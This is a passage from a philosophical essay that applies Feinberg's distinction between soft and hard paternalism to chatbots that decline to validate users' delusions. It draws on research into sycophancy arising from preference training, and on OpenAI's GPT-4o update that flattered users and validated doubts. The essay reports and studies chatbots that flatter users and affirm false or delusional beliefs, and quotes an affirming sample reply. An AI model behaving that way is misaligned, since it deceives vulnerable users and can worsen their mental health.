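# Soft Paternalism and Chatbots That Decline to Validate Delusions

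## The question, and an example to test it on

Paternalism means interfering with a person, without their consent, for their own good. Standard examples include seat-belt laws and a doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare the patient. Philosophers have long disputed when anyone may treat a competent adult this way. Joel Feinberg gave an influential answer that distinguishes soft from hard paternalism by how voluntary the person's choice is.

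Chatbots provide a new case for the dispute. People who hold delusional beliefs talk to programs such as ChatGPT, sometimes for weeks, and ask them to agree. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm from such exchanges. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic have since added restrictions to their chatbots to address mental health. A developer can train a chatbot not to agree with delusional beliefs, but withholding agreement for the user's own good seems, at first sight, paternalistic.

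### What counts as a delusion

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives the example of a woman who was certain that a man loved her, because she thought he was sending her messages in the licence plates of cars from a particular state. Under the DSM-5's description, her belief is a delusion because it is fixed, meaning that no evidence against it changes her mind, and not because it is improbable.

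Nor does a delusion have to be false, although official definitions often say so. The glossary of the same manual still calls a delusion a false belief. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 definition, which CISMeF, a French catalogue of medical terms, reproduces, has "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others". Philosophers object that a husband can have a delusion that his wife is unfaithful and happen to be right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that in practice nobody can falsify some delusions, so it is unclear what "incontrovertible" proof against them would look like. (What would prove that no message is hidden in a router's traffic?)

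Evidence can correct an ordinary mistake. Suppose a man thinks the blinking light on his router means that a neighbour is using his connection. A technician shows him the list of connected devices, and he drops the idea. He was wrong, perhaps foolishly, but he wasn't deluded. If he had looked at the same list and concluded that the neighbour had bribed the technician, his belief would be closer to what psychiatrists mean by a delusion.

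Unusual convictions are harder to separate from delusions. Both manuals exclude beliefs that the person's culture shares, such as articles of religious faith. Critics call this exclusion arbitrary because it means that a belief shared by a whole group can't, by definition, be a delusion. The American Psychiatric Association concedes that it can be hard to tell a delusion from an idea that someone merely feels strongly about, and that the answer depends partly on how firmly the person keeps believing it when there is clear evidence against it. Some writers look at consequences instead, arguing that delusions tend to isolate people, while belief in a conspiracy theory can bind someone to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports exceptions to both patterns, and considerable evidence that delusion-like ideas are common among people with no diagnosis.

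So there is probably no sharp boundary. Karl Jaspers, the psychiatrist who in 1913 proposed certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content as working criteria, already thought it superficial to equate a delusion with a false belief that nobody can correct. *Delusion Is Not a Bug*, a paper in the *Hastings Center Report*, similarly treats a delusion as a structure of conviction that holds a person's world together under uncertainty. This is a practical difficulty for a chatbot, because a single message containing a strange claim doesn't show how the person responds to contrary evidence, and that response is how fixedness can be recognized.

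### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. Much of it seems to come from training on human preferences. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then collect human judgements of its responses, often by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses by predicting how people would judge them. Finally, they adjust the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

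Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this last step increases agreement with false claims. In the idealised version of the procedure, the new probability of a response is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Agreement with a false claim then rises exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. For gentle training this reduces to a comparison of average rewards.

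Training adds the most percentage points to the agreement rate when the original model often gave both answers, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, every agreeing response scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. After training, the model agrees about 54% of the time. If it had originally agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to just under 3%.

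Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers then selected responses by score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. So preference training doesn't always push towards agreement, but it does so often enough to matter. The questions covered trivia and general knowledge, so the percentage isn't an estimate for delusional claims.

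*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters reward agreement with something false because of familiar human biases: people prefer information that supports what they already think, and validation feels good in the short term. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a product. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days. Its early assessment was that the ratings were one of several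 changes that may have combined to cause the problem.

Experiments with users have had similar results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models of that period affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

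Newer models still show the pattern. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. On one benchmark, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without instructions and 54.8% when told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the uninstructed model stayed accurate 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. Yet people who talked to the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying. A developer who wants a chatbot to disagree with delusions is therefore working against what many users prefer.

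### Three ways to reply

Suppose a user writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through his router. A chatbot could answer in at least three ways:

- It could affirm the belief: "Yes, the timing you describe does suggest that your neighbours are signalling to you."
- It could acknowledge the feeling without affirming the belief: "That sounds frightening, and you must be worn out from being on your guard at home."
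- It could disagree: "I don't think your neighbours are sending you messages; a router's lights blink whenever any device uses the connection."

Here, validation means telling a user that a belief is true or well founded, and only the affirming reply does that. A chatbot can decline to validate by acknowledging the feeling, by disagreeing, or by saying something in between, such as "I have no way of knowing that, and I doubt it". In everyday speech, and often in therapy, "validation" means taking someone's feelings seriously, which a chatbot can do without agreeing that the router story is true.

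The acknowledging reply is easy to get wrong. "It must be awful to have your neighbours sending you messages" sounds sympathetic, but it accepts the whole claim as true. Cheng and colleagues argue that advice can also imply agreement, as when a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the reply offers suggestions without questioning X. If a user asks how to block the messages, replying with five tips on router security implies that there is something to block.

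It is also unclear what disagreement achieves. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the chatbot. The version didn't significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, though those who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely than those who talked to the uninstructed model to end up less confident. Reasonable people differ on such policies, so discussing them is very different from discussing a delusion. The result is at most a reason not to assume that a correct reply will correct the user's belief.

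### The man with the router

In this invented example, a man writes to a chatbot: "My neighbours send me messages through my router. Please confirm that this is real. I'm going to stop taking my antipsychotic." Antipsychotics are the main drugs doctors use to treat psychosis, a state in which delusions often occur together with hallucinations and disorganised thinking. His message contains a claim about the world, a request and a plan. It is the only information the chatbot has about him, and very different people could have sent it.

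In variant A he is in a first psychotic episode. A doctor prescribed the medicine a few weeks ago, and he now thinks that he never needed it. His belief about the messages is a modern version of an old kind of delusion. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in some cases through invisible wires. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis are liable to form overconfident beliefs on little evidence. Much of the support for this comes from an experiment in which people watch beads drawn from one of two jars, each with a different mix of colours, and say when they know which jar it is. People with delusions tend to ask for fewer beads before deciding. The finding now looks less secure, because the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2023 reanalysis in which the link between hasty answers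 and delusion-like beliefs shrank or vanished once careless participants were removed from the data. The example doesn't depend on this finding, because variant A stipulates that the illness has seriously reduced his ability to reason about the messages.

In variant B he reasons normally. He takes the medicine because of an episode many years ago and has been well since. Some weeks ago he noticed that the router's lights flickered when his neighbours came home, and when he asked the chatbot about it, it called the pattern striking. He kept a log, the chatbot found structure in it, and its confirmations gave him more to report. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop like this, in which the chatbot strengthens the user's belief and the user's messages then shape what it writes next. He has now concluded that the messages are real and that the old diagnosis was a mistake.

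The man in variant B is perhaps not deluded on the DSM-5 wording. He believed a source he took to be reliable, and he might give up the belief at once if someone showed him how the chatbot had misled him. His belief has the content of a delusion but, so far as anyone knows, not the fixedness. The example depends on the assumption that an ordinary reasoner could be led this far. Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that anyone may be susceptible to sycophantic AI, but they measured how right people felt in a quarrel with someone they knew, and it takes a good deal more to make a person believe in messages from a router.

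In variant C, the man is a novelist whose narrator believes in the messages and is about to stop treatment. The novelist wants the chatbot to play along so he can hear how the conversation would go. He doesn't share the narrator's belief or take the medicine himself, so a "yes" wouldn't mislead him about his neighbours. A careful reply about his worries would be useless to him and possibly insulting.

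A chatbot that reads only the message can't tell these men apart. Always declining to agree would deny the novelist something he wants for good reasons, while always agreeing would make the ill man more certain just as he is deciding to give up his treatment. Agreeing with the man in variant B would continue the process that misled him. He might well be grateful to be contradicted, although he didn't ask for it.

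All three are adults, and each has made a clear request. Respect for a person's autonomy, their authority to run their own life by their own judgement, ordinarily counts in favour of doing what they ask, or at least against overruling them for their own good. Is declining to confirm the belief compatible with respect for this man's autonomy, and what would we have to know about him to conclude that it is?

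## Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism

Feinberg developed his distinction from a case in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks that a public officer "or anyone else" may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". If the man is warned and still wants to cross, Mill would let him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

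### The two permissions

In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) drew a general rule from this case. He found it preposterous for the state to act as everyone's guardian, but it seemed reasonable to him to have some laws that seem to treat adults as children, such as those requiring a prescription for dangerous medicines. His solution, reprinted in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (1973), was that the state may stop harmful self-regarding conduct only if it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if officials need to step in briefly to find out whether it is. Conduct is self-regarding when its risks fall mainly on the person doing it, or on others who consent to them.

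The rule permits two things. The first is preventing harmful conduct that is substantially non-voluntary. A man who puts arsenic on his eggs because he mistakes it for salt hasn't chosen to poison himself, so someone who knocks the plate out of his hands isn't overruling such a decision.

A longer example in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* concerns Mr Roe, who asks Dr Doe for a drug that Doe says will harm him. If Roe replies that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and Feinberg treats his taking it as substantially less than voluntary because he doesn't mean to take a harmful drug. If Roe replies that he wants to be harmed, he has the facts right, but the choice is so odd that Feinberg presumes it isn't fully voluntary until evidence shows otherwise. The most troublesome reply is that the pleasure is worth the risk. If the drug gives an hour's mild euphoria followed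 by a painful death, Feinberg again presumes that the choice isn't voluntary. If it does its damage over twenty or thirty years, as cigarettes do, Feinberg points out that many rational people accept such risks. In that case the state may warn Roe as vividly as it likes, and perhaps tax the drug, but not forbid it.

A choice can therefore be foolish and still be voluntary. Feinberg adds in a note that rational people, including great philosophers, can hold beliefs that other rational people find unreasonable, so one unreasonable belief is poor evidence of general irrationality. Even substantially non-voluntary choices deserve protection unless there is good reason to think them dangerous, so no one has grounds to stop a drunk man from walking home along a safe street.

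The rule also permits someone to interfere briefly when they don't yet know whether the conduct is voluntary. In Feinberg's 1973 chapter, John Doe is about to chop off his hand with an axe. A policeman, or anyone else, may stop him by force, because there is a strong presumption that nobody would choose this voluntarily. Evidence can rebut the presumption, and Feinberg imagines a tribunal that hears the case and lets Doe go ahead if it finds him calm, competent and free. The tribunal judges only whether the choice "really is his", not whether losing a hand is wise. The stronger the presumption, the more careful the procedure and the stricter the standards of evidence.

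This permission ends once the answer is known. If someone agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and badly informed, others may delay the deal until morning. But if he agrees again when sober and fully informed, a soft paternalist has no further ground for stopping him. In the encyclopedia article *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) accepts that observers may at first assume that very self-destructive conduct is involuntary, but warns that if they keep calling it involuntary because of its bad consequences, whatever they learn about the person's state of mind, they are imposing their own standards of what is reasonable.

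### Two rival views

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, the third of four volumes on what the state may make criminal, calls this position soft paternalism. He contrasts it with hard paternalism, which would let the law protect competent adults from the harmful consequences "even of their fully voluntary choices". (His earlier chapter called the hard view "strong" paternalism, and some writers still use "weak" and "strong" for the pair.)

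Feinberg wasn't sure that soft paternalism deserved its name, since its aim is to carry out a person's real choice. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp had argued that it was only an application of the principle that the law may prevent people from harming others. Feinberg agreed about cases with two parties. If A exploits B's drunken consent, the law can stop A from wronging B. But when a man is about to eat arsenic by mistake, there is no second person to restrain. Somebody has to interfere with the man himself, for his own good and without his consent, so it is natural enough to call this paternalism.

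Hard antipaternalism, by contrast, holds that no one may restrict a competent adult's uncoerced choice for that adult's own good, even if the choice is ignorant or confused. Taken literally, this view would forbid using force to stop the man with the arsenic, but would allow shouting at him. Soft paternalists would stop him but leave a well-informed smoker alone. Hard paternalists would also stop him, and would consider stopping the smoker if the benefit were large enough.

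The philosopher Richard Arneson criticised Feinberg both before and after coming to accept hard paternalism. In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Arneson defended Mill's ban on paternalism and described Feinberg's 1971 rule as a "very severe hedging" of it. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), he accepted hard paternalism but still thought that Feinberg had dismissed hard antipaternalism too quickly.

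### The argument from sovereignty

Feinberg's reason for drawing the line at voluntariness comes down to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Persons are sovereign over their own lives.
2. Their sovereignty protects choices that are their own, and only those.
3. A substantially non-voluntary choice is not the person's own.
4. So preventing such a choice doesn't violate the person's sovereignty.

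Concluding that a choice is not voluntary enough removes an objection to interfering with it, but is not itself a reason to interfere. The reason has to come from the harm the choice would cause, so a drunk man may walk home if the walk is unlikely to hurt him.

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), Feinberg describes sovereignty as a person's right to decide what happens in their own life, modelled on a nation's authority over its territory. A life that someone endangers by his own rashness, he writes, "belongs to him and to no one else". Sovereignty is all or nothing. One foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters violates it just as a squadron of fighter jets over the capital does, although the jets are a more serious matter. In the same way, a seat-belt law violates a person's sovereignty, and even a large benefit can't outweigh that. Feinberg suggests that liberals who want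 to allow such laws should redraw the boundary around important decisions, such as whom to marry or what career to enter. He doesn't claim to prove that people are sovereign, but hopes readers will recognise the idea in their attitudes towards themselves.

Arneson considers absolute protection of this kind fanatical. People can infringe a right a little or a lot, and a seat-belt law frustrates self-determination far less than a theocracy that regulates every important choice. He thinks it can be right to interfere when the infringement is slight and the benefit to the person is enormous. His main example is a young man called Tom who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as losing out on a job or learning that someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. Tom isn't mentally ill, and he knows he would get over it. If his choice is voluntary, Feinberg must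 say Tom has a right to act on it.

In practice Feinberg would almost certainly stop Tom. He presumes that a wish to die is non-voluntary until shown otherwise, and he demands more voluntariness as the harm becomes graver. But Arneson stipulates that Tom meets any such demand, so this reply avoids his question. Edmundson (2005) gives a better one in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*. Arneson argues that Tom may not throw away his life because everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of their life. Edmundson replies that this involves an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, roughly one based on an ideal of how to live and not just on what the person wants. He considers this a serious drawback but concedes that it may be worth accepting.

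Tom's case makes it hard to believe that sovereignty is absolute, but the argument still works if sovereignty only usually outweighs a person's good. Hard and soft paternalists would both allow interference with people whose harmful choices really are non-voluntary. They disagree about lucid people, and only hard paternalism could justify a chatbot in overruling a lucid user for his own good.

The hard antipaternalist's objection is more awkward, because it starts from Feinberg's own comparison between a person and a sovereign nation. Arneson points out that a nation's sovereignty includes the right to mismanage its affairs and to base its policies on "dreams and delusions rather than on facts and logic". If Mexico's government adopted a domestic policy based on demonstrably false claims, the policy would still be Mexico's, and American troops sent to prevent it would violate Mexico's sovereignty.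 The antipaternalist therefore asks why a false belief should deprive a person's choice of the same protection.

Feinberg can't easily answer that persons are less sovereign than nations, because he argues in his 1983 lecture that where the two differ, the person has the stronger claim to sovereignty. Outsiders may intervene in a state to stop a massacre because its parts are people with rights of their own, but a person's limbs and desires have no rights to defend.

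He has a better answer in the same lecture, where he says that I alone decide what happens to my body "so long as I am capable of deciding". A similar condition applies to nations. If a clerk forges a decree ordering the treasury to send its gold abroad, and a foreign government blocks the shipment, that government hasn't overruled the nation, because the nation never decided to send the gold. A choice made in delirium is arguably like the forged decree. But this answer doesn't help with ignorance, because when a cabinet acts on false intelligence, its decision is still the nation's.

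Feinberg therefore needs reasoning closer to Mill's to justify intervening when someone is ignorant of a danger. The troops in Arneson's example replace the Mexican government's judgement with their own and intend to keep doing so, whereas Mill's officer doesn't object to the man's aim in crossing the bridge and steps aside once the man knows the danger. A fairer comparison would be a foreign patrol boat that spots a mine in a channel, blocks a ship from entering, radios the captain, and then moves aside. Many people would see no affront to sovereignty in that, though Feinberg's remark about the fishing boat makes it difficult for him to agree. Arneson himself accepts that restrictions meant to give effect to a person's current view of his own good aren't properly called paternalistic.

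Hard antipaternalism also depends on voluntariness, since it protects only competent adults who act without coercion from interference. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, observes that competence and freedom from coercion are themselves parts of voluntariness, since even this view must let people stop an infant, or someone at gunpoint, from harming themselves. The two sides therefore differ over how much voluntariness to require. If the man with the router in variant A is too ill to be competent, both can accept protecting him. They disagree about variant B, where he is competent but misinformed. A diagnosis alone wouldn't show which variant applies, since Feinberg insists that many people who are properly called mentally ill keep their intellectual capacities unimpaired.

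### Choices that belong to no one

The remaining premise is that a non-voluntary choice isn't the person's own. *Harm to Self* argues that the law may protect a person from non-voluntary choices just as it may protect him from other people's choices, since non-voluntary choices are "the genuine choices of no one at all".

Arneson calls this an exaggeration. A man decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy, windy road. His choice is less than fully voluntary because he hasn't thought about it carefully, but he has always been impetuous, likes being that way, and would stand by the decision even if it ended badly. When others try to stop him, he says that it is his life and no one else's. It would be strange to tell him that nobody made the choice. Grill makes a similar point by distinguishing behaviour that is involuntary locally, at the moment of acting, from behaviour that is involuntary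 globally. A careless act can fit a careless character that the person regards as authentic.

The phrase "no one at all" can't be literally true of most of the choices Feinberg has in mind, because he holds that voluntariness comes in degrees. His more careful statements are weaker. The 1973 chapter calls choices alien to a person "insofar as" they are not voluntary, and *Harm to Self* refers to "grounds for suspecting" that a choice doesn't come from the person's own will. On this reading, a choice loses protection when it expresses the person too imperfectly to carry his authority, even if it isn't foreign to him.

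With the weaker premise, Feinberg can allow others to stop the driver briefly to find out whether he knows about the fog and still wants to race. If the driver explains, when calm, that he likes risks of this kind and accepts what may follow, his explanation is good evidence that the choice is his, however little thought he originally gave it. Feinberg can't dismiss it as nobody's choice before the driver has been asked.

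Ignorance is a harder case, and Mill's reasoning about it is weaker than it first appears. Grill objects that although the man doesn't want to fall into the river, he may well want to cross the bridge. People often want something without wanting its consequences, so turning him back does frustrate a desire. In an encyclopedia article, Grill adds that hardly anyone foresees all the consequences of what they do. If interference didn't restrict liberty whenever a consequence was unforeseen, far more interference would be justified than Mill could have accepted.

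Grill also considers a variation of the case in which a calm, intelligent woman who is well informed about the general condition of a bridge concludes that it is safe. We have studied the same information more thoroughly and firmly believe that the bridge will collapse. Grill considers her choice very voluntary, because she has made only one mistake and ignorance is just one of several things that reduce voluntariness. If so, a strict antipaternalist must let her die. Grill acknowledges that Feinberg can avoid this conclusion by requiring more voluntariness when death is at stake, but thinks this only postpones the problem, because an even smaller mistake could be just as fatal.

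Arneson instead reads Feinberg as holding that a gross mistake about a fact that matters to a decision automatically makes the decision substantially non-voluntary, however clear-headed the person is. Feinberg's text gives some support to both readings. He lists misinformation among the things that reduce voluntariness by degrees, but he says the man who mistakes arsenic for salt chooses completely involuntarily. Arneson's reading seems better in the case of the woman on the bridge. She means to cross a bridge that will hold, and this one won't, so she is as badly wrong about what she is doing as the man with the arsenic.

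This reading allows soft paternalists to interfere more, because intelligent people often make important factual mistakes. Pope, who defends hard paternalism under certain conditions, argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Feinberg's best defense is his insistence that we let people proceed once they know the facts. Mill's officer can't keep the man off the bridge once the man understands the warning, even if the officer still thinks him a fool.

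### The weight placed on voluntariness

Arneson combines the objections from both sides into a general criticism that soft paternalists struggle to answer either side. They can't easily accuse hard antipaternalists of caring too little about a person's good, because they also allow people to ruin themselves voluntarily. Nor can they easily appeal to self-determination against hard paternalists, because they have already qualified that ideal. They are left relying on the moral importance of the line between a choice that is just voluntary enough and one that isn't quite, and Arneson doubts that the line is important enough to support their position. A lucky person can have a splendid life without ever choosing very voluntarily, and an unlucky one can choose with great care and still meet with one disaster after another. Arneson regards voluntary choice as a tool and thinks we shouldn't value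 it as more than that.

He also argues that a ban on paternalism is unfair because it benefits the people who need help least. Some people, through no fault of their own, are much worse than others at making choices. They tend to be worse off already, and they could gain a great deal from paternalism, while good choosers gain little from it.

Feinberg would deny the assumption behind the two-front charge, that soft paternalism is a compromise between caring about people's good and caring about their freedom. His one concern is whether the choice is the person's own, which explains why he stops the man with the arsenic but leaves the smoker alone. Voluntariness makes this kind of difference outside paternalism too. If one party didn't enter a marriage or contract voluntarily, a court may annul it or set it aside without violating anyone's right to marry or make contracts. Grill mentions these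 examples and thinks his arguments extend to them. But then anyone who says voluntariness should count for little has to rethink a good deal of the law of consent.

The point about people who choose badly is harder to answer. Feinberg's presumptions would protect them from some of their worst choices, but not all, and he would have to accept that the right to decide leaves some people worse off.

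Grill has a more technical objection to the line itself. Under strict antipaternalism, a person's own good is a reason to interfere with a choice only when the choice falls below a threshold of voluntariness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that voluntariness runs from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.8, and someone is about to kill himself. The reason to save his life has a strength of 50, and the reason to respect his liberty has a strength of 10. If his choice scores 0.79, the case for stopping him is stronger by 40. If it scores 0.81, the reason to save his life no longer counts, and the case against stopping him is stronger by 10. A little more information or a slightly clearer head would therefore turn an overwhelmingly justified rescue into a clearly unjustified one.

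Grill offers antipaternalists a repair, in which the person's good counts for less and less as the choice becomes more voluntary. In the simplest version,

case for stopping = (1 − voluntariness) × good at stake − liberty.

At 0.79 this gives 0.5, and at 0.81 it gives −0.5. The answer still changes from yes to no, but now it does so where the reasons are almost evenly balanced, as we would expect in a borderline case.

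Under this repair, no fixed level of voluntariness short of 1 would guarantee that others leave a person alone, and Feinberg wanted that guarantee. If the good at stake were 500, for example, the same formula would favour stopping someone whose choice scored 0.95. Feinberg could defend a fixed line on practical grounds, since whoever writes rules has to draw one somewhere, and Grill grants that legal practice needs sharp lines for efficiency and transparency. But Feinberg presented his line as a matter of principle. The sliding version is more plausible to anyone who isn't committed to absolute sovereignty.

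Grill also worries about people below the threshold. Liberty matters to young teenagers, people with dementia, and anyone who is misinformed or in a hurry, but a doctrine that fully protects choices above the threshold seems to give no special protection to those below it. Grill notes elsewhere that people may object to meddling in their private lives even when they have misunderstood the situation.

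Feinberg's rule is less neglectful than this suggests, because it allows interference only with dangerous conduct. It gives less guidance on how much interference is acceptable once the conduct is dangerous and non-voluntary. It would be sensible to add that liberty still has to be weighed in those cases, so that a warning is preferable to force if a warning is enough. Grill replies that if weighing works for teenagers, it ought to work for adults too. Someone who adopts the sliding version can agree. Showing that the man's choice in variant A is non-voluntary therefore wouldn't justify every way of treating him for his own good.

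### From criminal law to private conduct

Feinberg asked what the state may make criminal, which is a narrower question than whether paternalism is wrong in general. He didn't apply his limits to everything a government does. Arneson reports that Feinberg thought a state could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Arneson reads him as accepting soft paternalism by individuals as well, but finds no clear view on whether a private person may act on hard paternalist reasons, for instance by exaggerating the dangers of cigarettes to get a friend to quit.

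There is a good argument for extending Feinberg's test beyond the state. If persons are sovereign over their own lives, a neighbour can violate that sovereignty too. Feinberg's examples of violations include an unwanted caress and surgery against the patient's will, both of which private individuals can commit. Private individuals may also intervene. Mill allows "anyone else" to turn the man back from the bridge, and Feinberg allows anyone to take hold of the axe. If a bystander may use force when a dangerous choice appears non-voluntary, it would be odd to forbid a gentler measure that worked as well.

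The prohibition on overruling voluntary choices carries over less easily. Criminal law threatens people with prison and official condemnation, while much private conduct involves no force or threat. Feinberg accepts that paternalism needn't be coercive. He borrows a case from Bernard Gert and Charles Culver, who wrote about paternalism in medicine, in which a doctor tells a dying woman that her son is well, knowing that he has just been killed trying to escape from prison. The doctor coerces nobody, but lying, like threatening, normally requires justification. So Feinberg's test can count against a private act only if someone shows that the act would wrong the person without a justification. Many things people do for one another's good, such as giving advice, don't meet that condition.

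Private organisations can also resemble the state in some ways but not others. Grill observes that legal paternalism applies one rule to large numbers of people, whatever their preferences and circumstances, and that the state can back its rules with supreme physical force. A company whose chatbot has millions of users also sets one policy for very different people, but it has no such force, and users can close the window. The company also has nothing like Feinberg's tribunal. The bystander who grabs the axe can leave it to others to hear evidence and decide whether John Doe's choice was his own. A chatbot usually has to reply using only what the user has told it, so extending to chatbots the permission to intervene briefly requires explaining what would replace the tribunal.

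## When a choice is voluntary enough

Under Feinberg's rule, whether anyone may interfere with a choice depends on how voluntary it is, which he treats as a spectrum. At the bottom are cases that hardly involve choosing, as when an explosion sends a man reeling, and cases in which someone picks something quite different from what he means to pick. At the top is the perfectly voluntary choice, which a competent adult makes calmly, under no pressure, and knowing all the relevant facts. Most choices fall somewhere in between. Feinberg doubts that we can always tell which of two choices is more voluntary, let alone give each a number, so the scores from 0 to 1 that illustrated Grill's objection are only a convenience.

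### What makes a choice less voluntary

Feinberg's list of things that can go wrong has more than twenty entries. Most of them fit under six headings:

- Coercion: an employee works through her holiday because her manager has threatened to sack her.
- Mistake about a material fact: a woman with a nut allergy eats a biscuit that she believes contains no nuts.
- Distorting emotion: a man resigns by email in the middle of a furious row with his boss.
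- Faulty reasoning: a gambler doubles his stake on black because red has come up five times running.
- Lack of deliberation: a shopper signs up for a credit card at the till without a thought for the interest.
- Incapacity: a man with advanced dementia reads out his bank details to a stranger on the phone.

Few choices meet every condition on the list, and Feinberg doesn't require them to. A severe headache can make someone's consent to a contract less than fully voluntary, but it doesn't do the same to his decision to take an aspirin. A boxing judge's decision can be voluntary enough even though he has only a minute to make it, and so can an angry person's decision to stop doing favours for someone who has wronged him. If every false belief about consequences counted, nobody could place a losing bet voluntarily. Feinberg follows Aristotle in asking whether a person chose because of his ignorance,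 or merely while ignorant of something that would have made no difference. As a general guide, he asks whether a choice expresses the person's settled values and preferences, though he notes that people sometimes act out of character voluntarily.

Feinberg needed a standard between two that he found in Aristotle. Aristotle counted an act as voluntary unless outside force or ignorance of the circumstances produced it, so even infants and drunkards could act voluntarily. Under that standard, a soft paternalist would have very few people to protect. Aristotle's stricter idea of deliberate choice requires time, information and a clear head, and relatively few choices meet it. Feinberg had used this idea in his 1971 article but came to think that was a mistake, because soft paternalists who applied it would interfere about as often as hard paternalists.

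Incapacity is only one item on the list, so competent people, such as the threatened employee, can make non-voluntary choices. Callahan's *Paternalism and Voluntariness* (1986) criticised earlier discussions, including Feinberg's 1971 article, for treating non-voluntariness and incompetence as the same thing. *Harm to Self*, published the same year, lists competence as one condition among several. Feinberg also describes the reverse case, in which a patient with an intellectual disability prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, a choice as voluntary as anyone's.

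### A threshold that moves with the stakes

If voluntariness is a matter of degree, somebody has to say how much is enough. Feinberg answers that it depends on what the person stands to lose. Suppose a man who is very drunk makes three choices in one day, with his mind equally clouded each time. (The examples are Feinberg's, though he doesn't give them all to one man.)

| The drunk man's choice | What he risks | Can the harm be undone? | What others may do |
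| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering a ham sandwich | Nothing much | There is none to undo | Leave him alone |
| Jumping into a shallow, icy pond that he thinks is warm | An unpleasant chill | Yes | Warn him, but not hold him back |
| Jumping into a stream deep enough to drown in | Death | No | Hold him back until it is clear that he understands the danger |

The same muddled state of mind is good enough for the sandwich and the pond but not for the stream. A choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is worse or more likely, so a 50% chance of serious injury calls for more voluntariness than a 20% chance. It must also be more voluntary when the harm can't be repaired, because wrongly letting the person go ahead would then be a permanent mistake.

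Feinberg denies that this is a concession to hard paternalism, even though the badness of the outcome now affects what a person may do. He says the aim is still to save people from harm they haven't truly chosen to suffer or risk. Similarly, a bank checks the signature on a large cheque more carefully than on a small one, without disapproving of large payments.

However, the comparison with the bank only justifies more careful checking, and Feinberg also wants a higher degree of voluntariness, even when nobody doubts the person's state. Suppose we know that a woman has had two glasses of wine. She may buy a round of drinks, but perhaps she shouldn't sell her house, though we would learn nothing new about her by checking further. The best explanation is probably that she cares more about the second decision being fully her own. Most people want to make large decisions with a clear head and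 would thank a solicitor who told them to come back in the morning. A soft paternalist can accept this reason because it depends on her authority over her own life, not on whether she ought to sell.

The standard also depends on the conditions we judge against. Feinberg imagines a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence and can leave after one more if he spends it as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. By the standards of life outside, his agreement isn't voluntary, because the prospect of staying in prison puts almost as much pressure on him as a gunman's threat would. If we take prison as given, his agreement may be voluntary, provided that nobody has drugged, threatened or deceived him. Callahan adds that barring prisoners from research that free people may join would be unjustified paternalism, even when conditions are bad enough for us to presume that consent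 isn't voluntary. A ban would remove one of the prisoner's few options without reducing the pressure on him.

### Ignorance and impairment

The cause of a non-voluntary choice matters as well as the degree, because different causes call for different remedies. A choice is non-voluntary because of ignorance when it rests on a false belief about a relevant fact, and because of impairment when the chooser's ability to reason or to control their actions is seriously reduced.

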